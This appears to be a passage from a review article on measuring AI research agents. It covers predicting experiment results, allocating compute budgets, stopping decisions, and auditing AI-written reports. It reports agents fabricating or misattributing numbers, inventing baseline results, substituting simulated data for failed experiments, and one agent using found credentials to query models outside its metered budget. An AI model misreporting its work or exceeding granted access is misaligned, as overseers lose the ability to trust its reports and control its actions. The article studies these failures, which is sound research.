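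Using the previous score as the forecast gives an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because rerunning the same experiment gives slightly different results. The best models have closed about half the gap between these two errors, so their error is about 0.4.

Earlier studies asked models to pick the better of two options. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing on pairs of research ideas. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking picked the better of two machine learning solutions 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 58.8% of the time, over 18,438 comparisons. The materials differ too much to treat these results as a trend, since a finished solution contains far more information than a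 summary of an idea.

Bansal and colleagues asked models to predict the size of a code change's effect as well as its direction. They started from middling solutions to eight Kaggle competitions, had three models suggest 288 changes, and ran them. Five models then predicted the new score from the existing code and the proposed change. Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction right for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an *R*² of 0.49 with the outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Under a simple statistical model, picking its top-ranked idea would capture √0.49 = 70% of the gain from the best idea available.

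The 82% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary research. Bansal and colleagues asked for half the changes to make the score worse, to get a range of outcomes, and a predictor may recognise the changes that were meant to do harm. When every proposal is meant to help, the outcome is harder to predict. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, asked GPT-6-sol for ways to improve how various language models are trained, then did the training. For standard language models, 52.5% of its proposals made the results worse. Giving it the records of 300 past experiments cut this to 29.6%, but the average gain stayed about the same, so the records apparently made its proposals safer rather than better.

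Bansal and colleagues also report that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change improved the score by 2 units, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. Even a sensible forecaster would do this, because nobody can foresee the whole of an unusually large effect. To test whether the predictions are too small, we need the average actual change for a given prediction. The fitted line's slope of 0.61 and *R*² of 0.49 imply that actual changes averaged 0.49/0.61 ≈ 0.8 times what Opus 5.5 predicted, so its forecasts were slightly too large. The same calculation gives 0.6 to 0.7 for the other four models.

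All five also took part in TasteVal:

| Model | *R*² of predictions (Bansal and colleagues) | Compute multiplier (TasteVal) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 2.30 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 1.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 1.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

The order is the same in both columns, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. This is some convergent evidence, since one test requires a number and the other requires days of experimenting. But the multiplier also closely tracks general capability, and five models that differ in general capability could rank in this order on almost any two difficult tests.

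A model can predict experimental results well without having research judgment. *MLE-World* (2026), which trains a model to predict the results of running machine learning code, found that statistics about the task alone predict many of the scores. A predictor can also fail when it is used to guide new proposals. Lin and colleagues trained a model to make proposals that another model predicted would work. The proposals drifted away from the experiments the predictor had data on, and its rankings eventually became worse than random. Running some of the top-rated proposals and giving the predictor the real results largely prevented this. Accuracy on a fixed set of old experiments is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will judge experiments it chooses itself.

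### Telling an effect from noise

Interpreting results includes deciding whether a difference is real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, models did this worse than the experts. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

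Knowing how much results vary between runs can matter a lot when a researcher tries many changes. Suppose someone tests twenty changes that have no effect, with one run each, and the noise is roughly normal. The best of the twenty will on average score about 1.9 standard deviations above the true value. A researcher who doesn't know the standard deviation could easily mistake this for a real improvement and base the next ten experiments on it.

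Yet Fable 5.1's multiplier was 1.72, so the habit can't have hurt its performance much. One likely reason is that the tasks have little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each, the variation was small compared with the typical change between experiments, which is the source of the 0.21 minimum error for predictions. Repeating a run also uses GPU hours that could go to testing a new idea. A submission earns the same score whether or not the Researcher understands why it works, so a false belief does no harm unless it leads to a bad choice later.

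The filter project is different because its product is a claim about whether filtering helps, so mistaking noise for an effect ruins the result. It would be easy to test this skill directly by giving a model the results of several pairs of methods, each run with a few seeds, and asking which differences would persist after a hundred more runs. The evidence from TasteVal is an impression from reading transcripts, without any counts, so it deserves much less weight than the multipliers.

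### How far the comparison with experts can be trusted

The expert baseline is the best human attempt at each task, from an average of three attempts, while a model's multiplier is the average of six runs. This favours the humans. A typical expert would have done worse, so Opus 5.5's lead over typical experts is probably larger than 2.30. But with so few people per task, the baseline could change considerably depending on whether one of them did exceptionally well.

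Other features may have favoured the models. The experts had to direct an AI through precise written descriptions. In the best human attempts, the monitor rejected 5.6 descriptions per run, compared with about 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the experts' rejected descriptions were turned down for leaving something out. The experts improved with practice, and rejections used no GPU time, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't think this clearly held them back. However, they compared split and undivided work only for Opus 4.8, and people used to reading their own code and logs may lose more from the split than a model does. Anthropic's models may also write descriptions that suit an Anthropic Coder.

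How long a model thinks also affects its score. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 1.29 at the maximum. In another setup, it had to keep thinking while its experiments ran, and it often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results. On six tasks, this made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement. A multiplier therefore describes a model in a particular setup. Models could also be given more time to think, since a run with Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

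The choice of tasks probably matters more than any of this. Jaffe and Sherburn picked problems on which an expert could make substantial progress in 40 hours on one GPU, with scoring that usually takes under ten minutes. That excludes problems where the first month of work produces nothing, and experiments so large that a researcher gets only one attempt. Keeping the tasks secret prevents models from learning the answers, but it means outsiders can't judge how realistic the tasks are. Like those in PaperBench and AIRS-Bench, the tasks supply the research problem, so they don't test the ability to choose one.

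Within each task, TasteVal uses a single score for designing experiments, interpreting them and dividing up the budget. The Researcher both chooses the experiments and interprets the results. The split between Researcher and Coder could be extended to separate these skills, by giving those two jobs to different models.

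## Run-log studies of budgeting, stopping and changing direction

A compute multiplier shows how far a researcher got with 40 GPU-hours, but not whether they would have got further by dividing those hours differently. Resource management is the skill of dividing them, and it is the part of prioritization that comes after choosing the research problem. It consists of deciding how much of the budget to give each idea, when to stop a run, when to abandon a direction, and when to finish the project.

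Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, describe the problem as a sequence of choices in which an agent can write or revise a plan, carry one out, or stop. Planning and experimenting both use up the budget, so the right choice depends on how much is left as well as on the results so far. An unusual new idea may be worth trying with 90% of the budget left but not with 10%.

Agents' logs record these decisions, but not what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Judging a decision therefore requires something to compare it with.

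### Eight ideas and forty GPU-hours

Suppose a researcher has eight ideas for filtering web text and doesn't know which is best. Testing each one with a five-hour training run takes 8 × 5 = 40 GPU-hours. The researcher could instead run all eight for one hour, keep the better half, double the time, and repeat.

| Round | Ideas | Hours each | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
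| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

This takes 32 GPU-hours, and the winner's last run is eight hours long instead of five. If each run continues from the previous one, the winner gets 15 hours of training in total. Computer scientists call this method successive halving. It is a good baseline because it requires no judgment about the ideas.

Halving fails when early results are misleading. An idea that starts slowly may be in the bottom half after one hour even if it would have been the best after eight. An idea can also start well and fall behind later. A very strict filter leaves little text, so it may score very well while every document is new, then fall behind once training starts to repeat them. If the scores at all three cuts were pure noise, the best idea would have a one in eight chance of surviving. Someone who manages a budget well has to judge how long a run must last before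 its score is informative.

### How agents spend their time

*ResearchGym* took its five tasks from prominent 2025 conference papers, removed each paper's own method, and asked agents to beat the remaining baselines. A GPT-5 agent attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 attempts, by 11.5%, and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average.

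Scores usually stopped rising after about nine hours, and agents spent most of the remaining time on retries, debugging and repeats of similar experiments. Some agents also misjudged when to stop a run. One launched three training jobs in parallel, saw that their logs were empty, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Another, using Claude Opus 4.5, kept waiting for a training run that had crashed. It checked the log file at least six times over eight hours and noticed that the timestamp had not changed, but guessed that the output was delayed.

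One agent gave up too early and the other too late, but both had misjudged whether a job was still working. Making that judgment is part of debugging, so a count of bad stopping decisions would partly measure debugging skill.

Agents also made more ordinary budgeting mistakes. They started large runs before checking the code, left too little time for scoring, and kept patching the first approach that ran. In more than 20 runs on one task, every agent proposed a variant of the same two-part method. *ResearchGym* does not report how common each of these failures was, and GPT-5 is now an old model.

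Agents given a short description of the withheld method still fell short of the published result, though their average score rose from 0.39 to 0.53 of it. Two runs implemented the idea successfully but still scored below the baselines.

Newer models also waste a lot of computing time. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) built a simulated GPU that replays recorded training runs. An eight-hour job still takes eight hours and returns the original run's numbers, so the right answer to each task and a careful schedule for reaching it are known in advance.

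In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had four GPUs and had to decide which of nine optimizers (rules for adjusting a model's weights during training) to adopt. An optimizer had to train fast enough and beat a baseline to qualify. It was clear within half an hour that eight of the nine couldn't qualify, and a careful schedule that stops them at that point takes 4.0 hours. Opus 5.5 ran all fifty available training runs to the end, which took 19.0 hours. Its answer was right, and the GPUs were busy 93% of the time. The run cost about $2 in model time and $520 in GPU time.

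Pakhomov and colleagues found that, across eight models and nine tasks, agents spent 52% of their GPU time on work that the answer required and 22% on work it didn't, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26%. These figures probably overstate the waste in ordinary research, because the researchers screened 28 task designs, kept nine on which agents wasted time, and dropped twelve on which agents wasted too little.

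### Changing only the search strategy

Waste matters less if agents reach equally good results however they divide their effort. *FML-bench* tested this by giving six research agents the same model (GPT-5.4), code editor and software for running experiments. The agents differed in how they generated ideas, remembered results and chose what to try next. Each agent attempted all 18 tasks three times, with 100 experiments per attempt.

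The simplest agent used greedy search, which keeps a change only if it improves the validation score. The most complex agent used tree search, which keeps several lines of work open and returns to the most promising. Their average improvements were almost identical, at 0.192 and 0.193 of the possible range. The other four agents averaged between 0.132 and 0.178.

The two leaders did well on different tasks. Greedy search ranked first where small changes often helped, but sixth where most changes failed. A new agent that started greedily and switched to several branches when progress stalled averaged 0.208. Its lead is small, and its designers had already seen the other agents' results on the same 18 tasks, so the idea still needs testing on new tasks.

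*FML-bench* also shows why slow starters are hard to judge. The tree-search agent took longer than any other to beat the baseline, made 30% of its gain in the second half of the budget, and finished first. Another agent, AIRA, had almost the same pattern, with 32% of its gain in the second half, but tied for last.

Across all 324 runs, neither the number of tokens used nor the elapsed time correlated significantly with the final result. Runs that beat the baseline early tended to end with larger gains (a correlation of −0.29 between the step of the first improvement and the final gain). However, this correlation pools all the tasks, so it may only show that easy tasks produce early, large gains.

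Yu and colleagues came closer to isolating allocation. In their system, one agent writes research plans, another carries them out, and a separate rule picks which plan to develop next. They changed only the rule. Their own version chooses among the branches it has already tried with probability proportional to

(average score of the branch)^*α*, where *α* = min(1/*r*, 10)

and *r* is the share of the budget that is left. Take two branches with scores of 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget left, *α* is 1 and the rule picks the better branch 67% of the time. At the halfway point it does so 80% of the time, and with a tenth left, 99.9%. The rule explores early, when there is still time to use what it learns.

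| Rule | GPT-5, eight tasks | GPT-5-mini, six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts to the remaining budget | 0.598 | 0.537 |
| Greedy, or nearly so (*α* = 10) | 0.563 | 0.507 |
| Standard tree search | 0.551 | – |
| Random | 0.546 | 0.502 |
| Fixed *α* = 3 | – | 0.452 |

With GPT-5, the adaptive rule scored 6% to 10% higher than the alternatives. But each rule had only one search per task, and the GPT-5-mini results suggest that chance has a large effect. A fixed *α* of 3 falls between random choice and *α* = 10, so its score should be close to theirs, but it was 0.05 lower than both. If that gap is noise, a lead of 0.03 for the adaptive rule could be too.

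The test also differs from real research. Half of the GPT-5 tasks came from FIRE-Bench, so the search relied on scores against a published answer, which nobody has when the question is new. The system keeps working until it reaches a limit, so the experiment doesn't test the decision to stop.

Finally, Yu and colleagues measured the budget in tokens and ignored GPU time, which is often the main cost. In a four-day project described in *Athanor* (2026), the agents' model use accounted for 9% of the total cost, and GPU time accounted for nearly all the rest. The agents spent 3.6% of their session time reasoning and 87% waiting for jobs. A rule that saves tokens might not save much money on a project like that.

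### A visible budget

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) charged agents in dollars for data generation, training and evaluation, but not for their own thinking. Six agents each tried to improve a small open model on five benchmarks, with $500 per benchmark. Every service reported its cost, and agents could check their balance at any time.

The index in the table measures what share of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score the agent closed, averaged over the five benchmarks.

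| Agent | Software | Budget spent | Index | Index per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Claude Code | 76% | 0.481 | 0.025 |
| Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 83% | 0.453 | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Code | 44% | 0.434 | 0.040 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 54% | 0.409 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex | 34% | 0.332 | 0.039 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 6% | 0.208 | 0.129 |

Across the six agents, the rank correlation between spending and the index is 0.89. Meng and colleagues conclude that spending doesn't explain the ranking, because Opus 5 beat Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek beat Astra while spending less, but those are the only two exceptions. The correlation could still be misleading with so few agents, and it doesn't show that spending more causes better results. An agent that keeps finding useful things to try will both spend more and score higher.

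Meng and colleagues also doubled the budget for Opus 5 and Astra on two benchmarks. Three of the four scores rose, two of them by less than 0.03. The fourth fell by 0.06, although Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440. None of the four runs used its whole budget, so the budget evidently did not limit their scores.

### Scoring allocation separately from ideas

An agent with excellent ideas can waste half its budget and still beat a careful agent with poor ones. To separate the two, an evaluator can measure regret:

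regret = result of the best allocation in hindsight − result of the agent's allocation

Regret is the best score an agent could have reached with its ideas and budget, minus the score it did reach. Suppose one agent's best idea would have scored 0.80, but the agent dropped it early and finished with 0.76. Its regret is 0.04. Another agent's best idea was worth only 0.60, but the agent found it and finished with 0.60. Its regret is zero, although its result is much worse.

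The drawback is that somebody has to run the ideas the agent rejected. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses a simple version in which a model picks three of 16 proposed changes to run, and regret is the gain lost by missing the best one. Training models to predict experimental results reduced this regret by 58% on average when the training examples came from the same research setting, and by 52% when they came from others. This test measures how well a model chooses what to run, but not how well it decides when to stop.

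Evaluators also can't calculate regret by adding up missed opportunities. In *EVERMINE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search for signals to predict cryptocurrency prices. They restored the exact state in which an agent had rejected some candidate signals, then tested those signals. Some would have improved the portfolio on their own, but adding all the rejected signals one after another made the final result slightly worse in both batches they tried. Improvements to a language model can overlap in the same way.

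Regret is also a harsh standard, because the best allocation in hindsight uses information that nobody had in advance. It is fairer to compare the agent with a sensible rule that uses only the information the agent has. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) makes this comparison in a simulated laboratory where every measurement is noisy. Five models had to divide a fixed budget of measurements between new candidates and repeat tests of promising ones. Three used most of the budget on repeats. On one set of candidates, another model made the opposite mistake and trusted single readings, and all five made a worse final choice on that set than a basic scripted strategy did. The candidates were biological, but machine learning researchers make the same kind of decision when they choose between trying new ideas and running extra seeds.

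Progress per unit of budget is easier to measure, but it usually reflects the quality of an agent's ideas as well as how it allocates the budget. It measures allocation best when only the allocation changes. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), for example, a model that picks which candidate solutions to run let an agent match its usual 24-hour performance in about 15 hours. Comparisons between different agents can be badly misleading, because the first gains usually use the least budget and the measure therefore favors agents that quit early. GPT-6 Sol has by far the highest index per $100 in the *RSIGym* table but the lowest index, and on two benchmarks it submitted its work without completing a single evaluation.

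The simplest measure is the budget left unused. Unused budget is a fault only if more work would have helped, and measuring it requires accurate accounting. Meng and colleagues had to stop one run in which Opus 5 found credentials for models outside the metered services and sent those models 15 requests that weren't counted against its budget.

### Why agents stop early

Agents often stop with plenty of budget left. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents unpublished research questions, and both runs used less than half of the model budget. The same study notes that, for the PostTrainBench leaderboard, somebody had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. In an extreme case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Qwen3.7-max wrote a hypothesis and a message that it was ready for its next instruction, then ended the run after about 65 seconds.

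An agent may stop early because it lacks ability, if it can't think of anything useful to do or misjudges what more work would achieve. Stopping early could also be a habit from training on conversations, in which a model does one piece of work and waits for a reply. The surrounding software may also be the cause. The Qwen run ended when the model finished its turn, and it would have continued if the software had automatically replied "go on".

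The *RSIGym* results fit all three explanations. The three agents in Claude Code took 32 to 45 hours in total over the five benchmarks, and the three in Codex took 16 to 19. But only OpenAI's models ran in Codex, and none of them ran in Claude Code. Running every model in both would show how much of the difference comes from the software.

Pakhomov and colleagues provide better evidence, although it concerns wasted GPU time rather than stopping. When the task was just to run fourteen short jobs on four GPUs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 1.45 times as long as necessary in all eight runs. When they added a sentence asking it to leave no GPU idle, the median of two runs was 1.02. The model could clearly schedule the jobs well, so its usual behaviour looks like a habit.

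On the nine harder tasks, a similar instruction was followed by a rise in the share of GPU time spent on unneeded work, from 21% to 26%. This is partly due to task selection, since tasks were kept only if the instruction left at least one model with much of its waste. New software removed over 80% of the extra time across five models. It made the agent write down which jobs the question required and which early results would make others unnecessary, and ordinary code then ran the plan. The models could evidently work out much of a good allocation, but didn't do so unprompted.

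To test directly whether an agent stops too early, researchers could save its state when it stops, ask it to predict how much further work would help, and then continue the project from several copies of the saved state.

| What happens next | Likely reason for stopping |
|---|---|
| Not even a stronger researcher makes progress | Nothing useful was left to do |
| Only a stronger researcher makes progress | The agent lacked ability |
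| The agent improves when told to go on, but predicted it wouldn't | It misjudged the value of more work |
| The agent improves when told to go on, as it predicted | Habit |
| The same model continues by itself in other software | The software |

None of these studies ran the whole comparison. *ResearchGym* ran part of it by resuming the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10. The results didn't improve, so GPT-5 had probably run out of things it could usefully do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* blames misjudgment and suggests that models trained on human writing don't know how much an agent can do in a few hours. Asking the agent for the prediction would test that directly and take almost no extra effort.

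## Audits of research reports written by AI

An agent usually leaves a report when it stops, and most people who use the work will read only that. A report can be good in three independent ways. It can be clear, so that readers can tell what the agent did and found. It can be faithful, with claims that match the code, logs and results. It can also draw conclusions no stronger than the evidence supports, which takes judgment even when every number is right.

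Suppose the filter project has no data-loading bug and produces these accuracy scores, in per cent:

| Training text | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 61.0 | 61.6 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Duplicate rule only | 61.5 | 61.1 | 61.9 | 61.5 |
| Full filter | 61.2 | 63.0 | 61.5 | 61.9 |

An AI-written report might include the sentence "Averaged over three seeds, the full filter raises accuracy from 61.3% to 63.0%, and removing the quality classifier lowers accuracy by 1.5 points." The sentence is clear but wrong, because 63.0% is the score for seed 2 alone. The true average gain is 0.6 points, not 1.7, and removing the classifier lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, not 1.5.

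Another report might give the correct averages and conclude that filtering web text improves language models. That report would be clear and faithful, but a gap of 0.6 points does not support its conclusion when the three filtered runs differ by up to 1.8 points. A report that listed all nine scores by file name, without explanation, would be faithful and cautious, but few readers would understand it.

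A report's numbers can mislead in several ways. If the report gave 62.4 for the classifier alone, which nobody ran, that number would be fabricated. Calling 63.0 an average would be misattribution, because it is the real result of a single run with seed 2. Selective reporting is harder to catch because every statement can be true. A report could say that the filter raised accuracy from 61.6 to 63.0 with seed 2, and leave out the other seeds. An auditor who looked up both numbers would find them correct, and could discover the omission only by checking the full list of runs.

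### How an audit works

An auditor first rewrites each statement as a claim specific enough to check. For the figure of 63.0, the claim would specify that it is an average accuracy, obtained with the full filter and three seeds. The auditor then traces the claim to a results file and the code that produced it, reruns the code if necessary, and classifies any mismatch.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated these steps in a system called ReAgent, described in *Beyond the Text*. ReAgent first extracts the claims and reads the code without running it, starting with the instructions and configuration files, then the parts that each claim depends on. One agent then plans which experiments to rerun, and another runs them. The second agent may repair a file path but may not change the method.

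ReAgent distinguishes a result that doesn't match from one that it couldn't check. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, and ReAgent got 30.66. The full pipeline had failed because a file that should have contained a trained model was a web page. The lower score was little evidence of whether the original was right, so ReAgent recorded the claim as blocked.

Shen and colleagues screened 188 code repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system. They excluded 92 that could not be verified, mostly because data or trained models were missing, and tested ReAgent on the other 96. They also checked by hand and found at least one conflict between report and code in 28 of the 96. The most common conflicts were algorithms that differed substantially from their descriptions (10 repositories) and test data or labels that leaked into training or tuning (7).

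Thirty-three repositories reproduced their reported numbers, but the code in eight of them contradicted the report. An auditor who only reran the code would have passed all eight. They would also miss the data-loading bug in the original filter project, which reading the code could reveal.

ReAgent agreed with the manual audit on both reading and running for 71% of repositories, compared with 35% for Codex, a general coding agent using the same model. ReAgent is weaker at the reading stage than this suggests. Its published recall and F1 score imply that it flagged 39 repositories at that stage, 16 of them wrongly. It was right about 78% of repositories, while an auditor that never flagged anything would have been right about 71%. Its flags are useful for deciding where a person should look, but they are not reliable enough to be treated as final.

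AI auditors are themselves hard to check. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) checks its auditor against answers that no model supplied: numeric tests written by scientists for code, reruns for results, and planted faults for data. Even so, some of the auditor's flags on code that had passed the tests pointed to real differences between the code and the task description.

A report can also pass an audit and still be wrong about something the audit didn't check. The audit in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) confirmed that functions named in a report existed and that parameters, citations and metrics matched the files. It could have passed a report with a badly overstated conclusion. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) argues that no procedure can always decide whether what a tool checked is what the author claimed, so a person has to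 stay involved.

Many systems don't leave enough evidence for an audit. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

### Numbers from the wrong run

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to write papers on 15 open problems, mostly in physics, chemistry and quantum computing. Scientists who had worked on each problem supplied a direction to pursue. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check by a judge based on GPT-6 Astra.

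A paper fails if it breaks any one of about 18 rules, so the failure rate is a poor measure of how bad the papers were. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) went through the individual verdicts and found that the papers had broken 20% of the rules. Papers broke the rule on matching the code 52% of the time and the rule on traceable numbers 38% of the time. The judge found hard-coded results only 1% of the time. In typical failures, a paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

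Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand.

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the right result | 158 |
| In the files, but from the wrong source | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |
| Not a result, such as a setting | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported results, 47 appeared somewhere in the agent's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate the share at 81% after adjusting for how they chose the sample, and conclude that misattribution is much more common than fabrication. Some papers reported a standard deviation as an average, credited the new method with the baseline's score, or presented one seed's result as an average over several. The other six results were not necessarily invented, because an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or taken it from an earlier paper.

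The 81% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the files contain so many numbers that an invented one would probably match something by accident. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted the reported values slightly to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files, almost the same as the rate for the unsupported numbers (47 of 53, or 89%). In one case, a paper gave 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum circuit, and the only match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The agent may have copied the wrong line or made the number up.

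Most wrong-source numbers matched a related quantity, such as the same measure for a different model, and only a few matched unrelated lines. This pattern is better evidence for misattribution, although some of the related matches could still be accidental, because an agent that runs many similar experiments saves many similar numbers.

### Checking where a number came from

Since nearly any number appears somewhere in the files, Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks the words around it. It compares the words near the number in the paper with the labels in the results file:

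score = words in common ÷ √(words in either × words in the paper's context)

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749, and a results file had 0.87487 under almost the same name, a match that gave the number a score of 0.38. The program certifies a number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of ten slightly different values. The second condition guards against accidental matches in files with many similar numbers.

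The program can still miss the error in the filter report. Suppose the paper's context is "full filter average accuracy" and the file's label is "full filter seed accuracy". They share three words and contain five distinct words in total, so the score is 3/√(5 × 4) ≈ 0.67. Only one word distinguishes the right source from the wrong one, so the program could easily certify 63.0 as the average.

The check certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and 78 of those 85 were traceable. But 80 of the 126 results it didn't certify were traceable too, so failing the check doesn't show that a result is an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognised 95% of the traceable results but accepted 19 of the 47 with the wrong source.

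Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the program on 99 of the papers. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. Part of the gap may come from how much each agent reports. The four Astra papers contained about 28 eligible numbers each, and Claude Opus 5's contained about 236. An agent that reports less has fewer numbers to keep track of, and a score based on the share of correct numbers doesn't penalize it for leaving out useful results.

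The pass rate also depends on the judge. On 30 of the papers, the original judge passed 6 and a judge based on Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. Both ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any particular pass rate.

### What has changed since 2025

The best-known earlier audit is by Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *MLR-Bench*. They had Claude Code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run experiments for ten machine learning tasks. In eight, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data rather than real experiments. The often-repeated figure of 80% comes from this result, but with only ten tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Often, an experiment failed to run and the agent substituted simulated results, even when instructed not to fabricate anything.

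Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out a larger audit in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* Three agents each wrote 39 papers across 13 areas of computer science in a setup called ResearchArena. An automated reviewer scored each paper from 0 to 10 without seeing the code. Then three AI reviewers scored it with access to the code and logs, and Zhang and colleagues inspected the papers and files themselves.

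| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from paper only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score from paper and files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper contradicts files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

The reviewers and their instructions changed when the files were added, so the drop in scores doesn't by itself show that seeing the files made reviewers harsher. The change in Claude Code's lead over Codex is more informative. It shrank from 0.52 to 0.09, as one would expect if Claude Code's papers looked better than the work behind them. However, the three agents were also the second set of reviewers, so favouritism towards their own papers could have affected the gap.

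Codex wrote the most faithful papers but ran too few experiments more often than Claude Code did. It described many of its papers as pilot studies. An agent can evidently report weak evidence faithfully, although three agents are too few to establish how strongly faithful reporting and the quality of the evidence are related.

Claude Code's rate fell from 80% in Chen and colleagues' audit to 31% in Zhang and colleagues' audit, even though the second audit counted more kinds of mismatch, including wrong settings. The drop probably reflects a real improvement, but the tasks and methods differ too much to say how large it is. Kimi Code still invented results, reporting them for baselines it never ran. But in the other 2026 audits, the usual problem is that the paper wrongly describes work that was actually done. For example, Shen and colleagues found hard-coded results in only one of 96 repositories,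 and no invented datasets.

### Whether automated reviewers can replace people

Zhang and colleagues also gave the paper-only reviewer 200 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It gave accepted papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25. The human reviewers' gap was 1.52. This comparison favors the human reviewers because their scores helped decide which papers the conference accepted, so a separate human panel would have shown a smaller gap. But 0.25 is still small. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the automated reviewer would score a random accepted paper higher than a random rejected one only about 60% of the time.

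Chen and colleagues report a more favourable result. Ten experts reviewed AI-written papers, and their scores differed from an AI judge's by about as much as they differed from one another's. No difference was statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss one. Also, if experts disagree a lot, a judge can match their level of agreement without being very good. However, the AI judge could read the code, and it caught more invented results than the experts, who had to rely on signs such as a random method scoring 0.65 when it should have scored 0.5.

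Human reviews are also becoming a less reliable standard. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were almost entirely AI-generated, despite a ban. It compared 9,000 AI-written reviews with 9,000 human-written ones and found that the two groups praised and criticized papers for different things.

Fluent, confident prose can sway automated reviewers. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), the reviewers' scores rose as a language model polished more of a human-written paper without changing its content. For *Style over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 ICLR papers in a more confident and a less confident style. The AI reviewers consistently preferred the more confident versions. How closely the English resembled a native speaker's mattered much less.

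The original papers had 1.5 hedges, such as "may" or "appears to", per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones. Because the cautious versions were much further from the originals, the reviewers' preference for the confident versions may be more a penalty for heavy hedging than a reward for confidence. Either way, an agent trained to please these reviewers would learn to cut hedges, including those that the evidence requires.

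### Measuring clarity

Most measurements of clarity are ratings by language models. Chen and colleagues had three models write complete papers, and AI judges scored the models between 7.40 and 7.75 out of 10 for clarity but only 3.35 to 4.05 for soundness. The judges evidently distinguished good presentation from good research, but their clarity scores barely separated the models. Zhang and colleagues also used AI agents as raters, with clarity as one of nine review criteria. Expert readers have judged far fewer reports, including the two that the original researchers rejected in the test on unpublished questions.

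Readers can rate a report as clear without having understood it, so measuring their understanding requires a comprehension test. An evaluator could give someone only the report on the filter, then ask how many seeds the researcher used, what the average accuracy was, and what happened without the classifier. Marking the answers against the report would measure its clarity, and marking them against the logs would also reveal unfaithful reporting. For example, a reader who answers that the full filter averaged 63.0% has understood the report correctly, but the report's figure is wrong.

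A test of a report's clarity would need human readers as well as models, because a model may easily follow a dense list of results that a person can't. Another option is to have somebody repeat the experiment using only the report, and count the questions they have to ask.

### Missing skill or dishonesty

An agent might report the wrong number because it lost track of its results, or because a better number would improve the paper. It can fabricate a result through carelessness, by failing to replace a placeholder in a draft, and it can misattribute one deliberately, by presenting the result from its best seed as an average. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' division is therefore too simple, since it treats fabrication as a question of intent and misattribution as a question of record-keeping.

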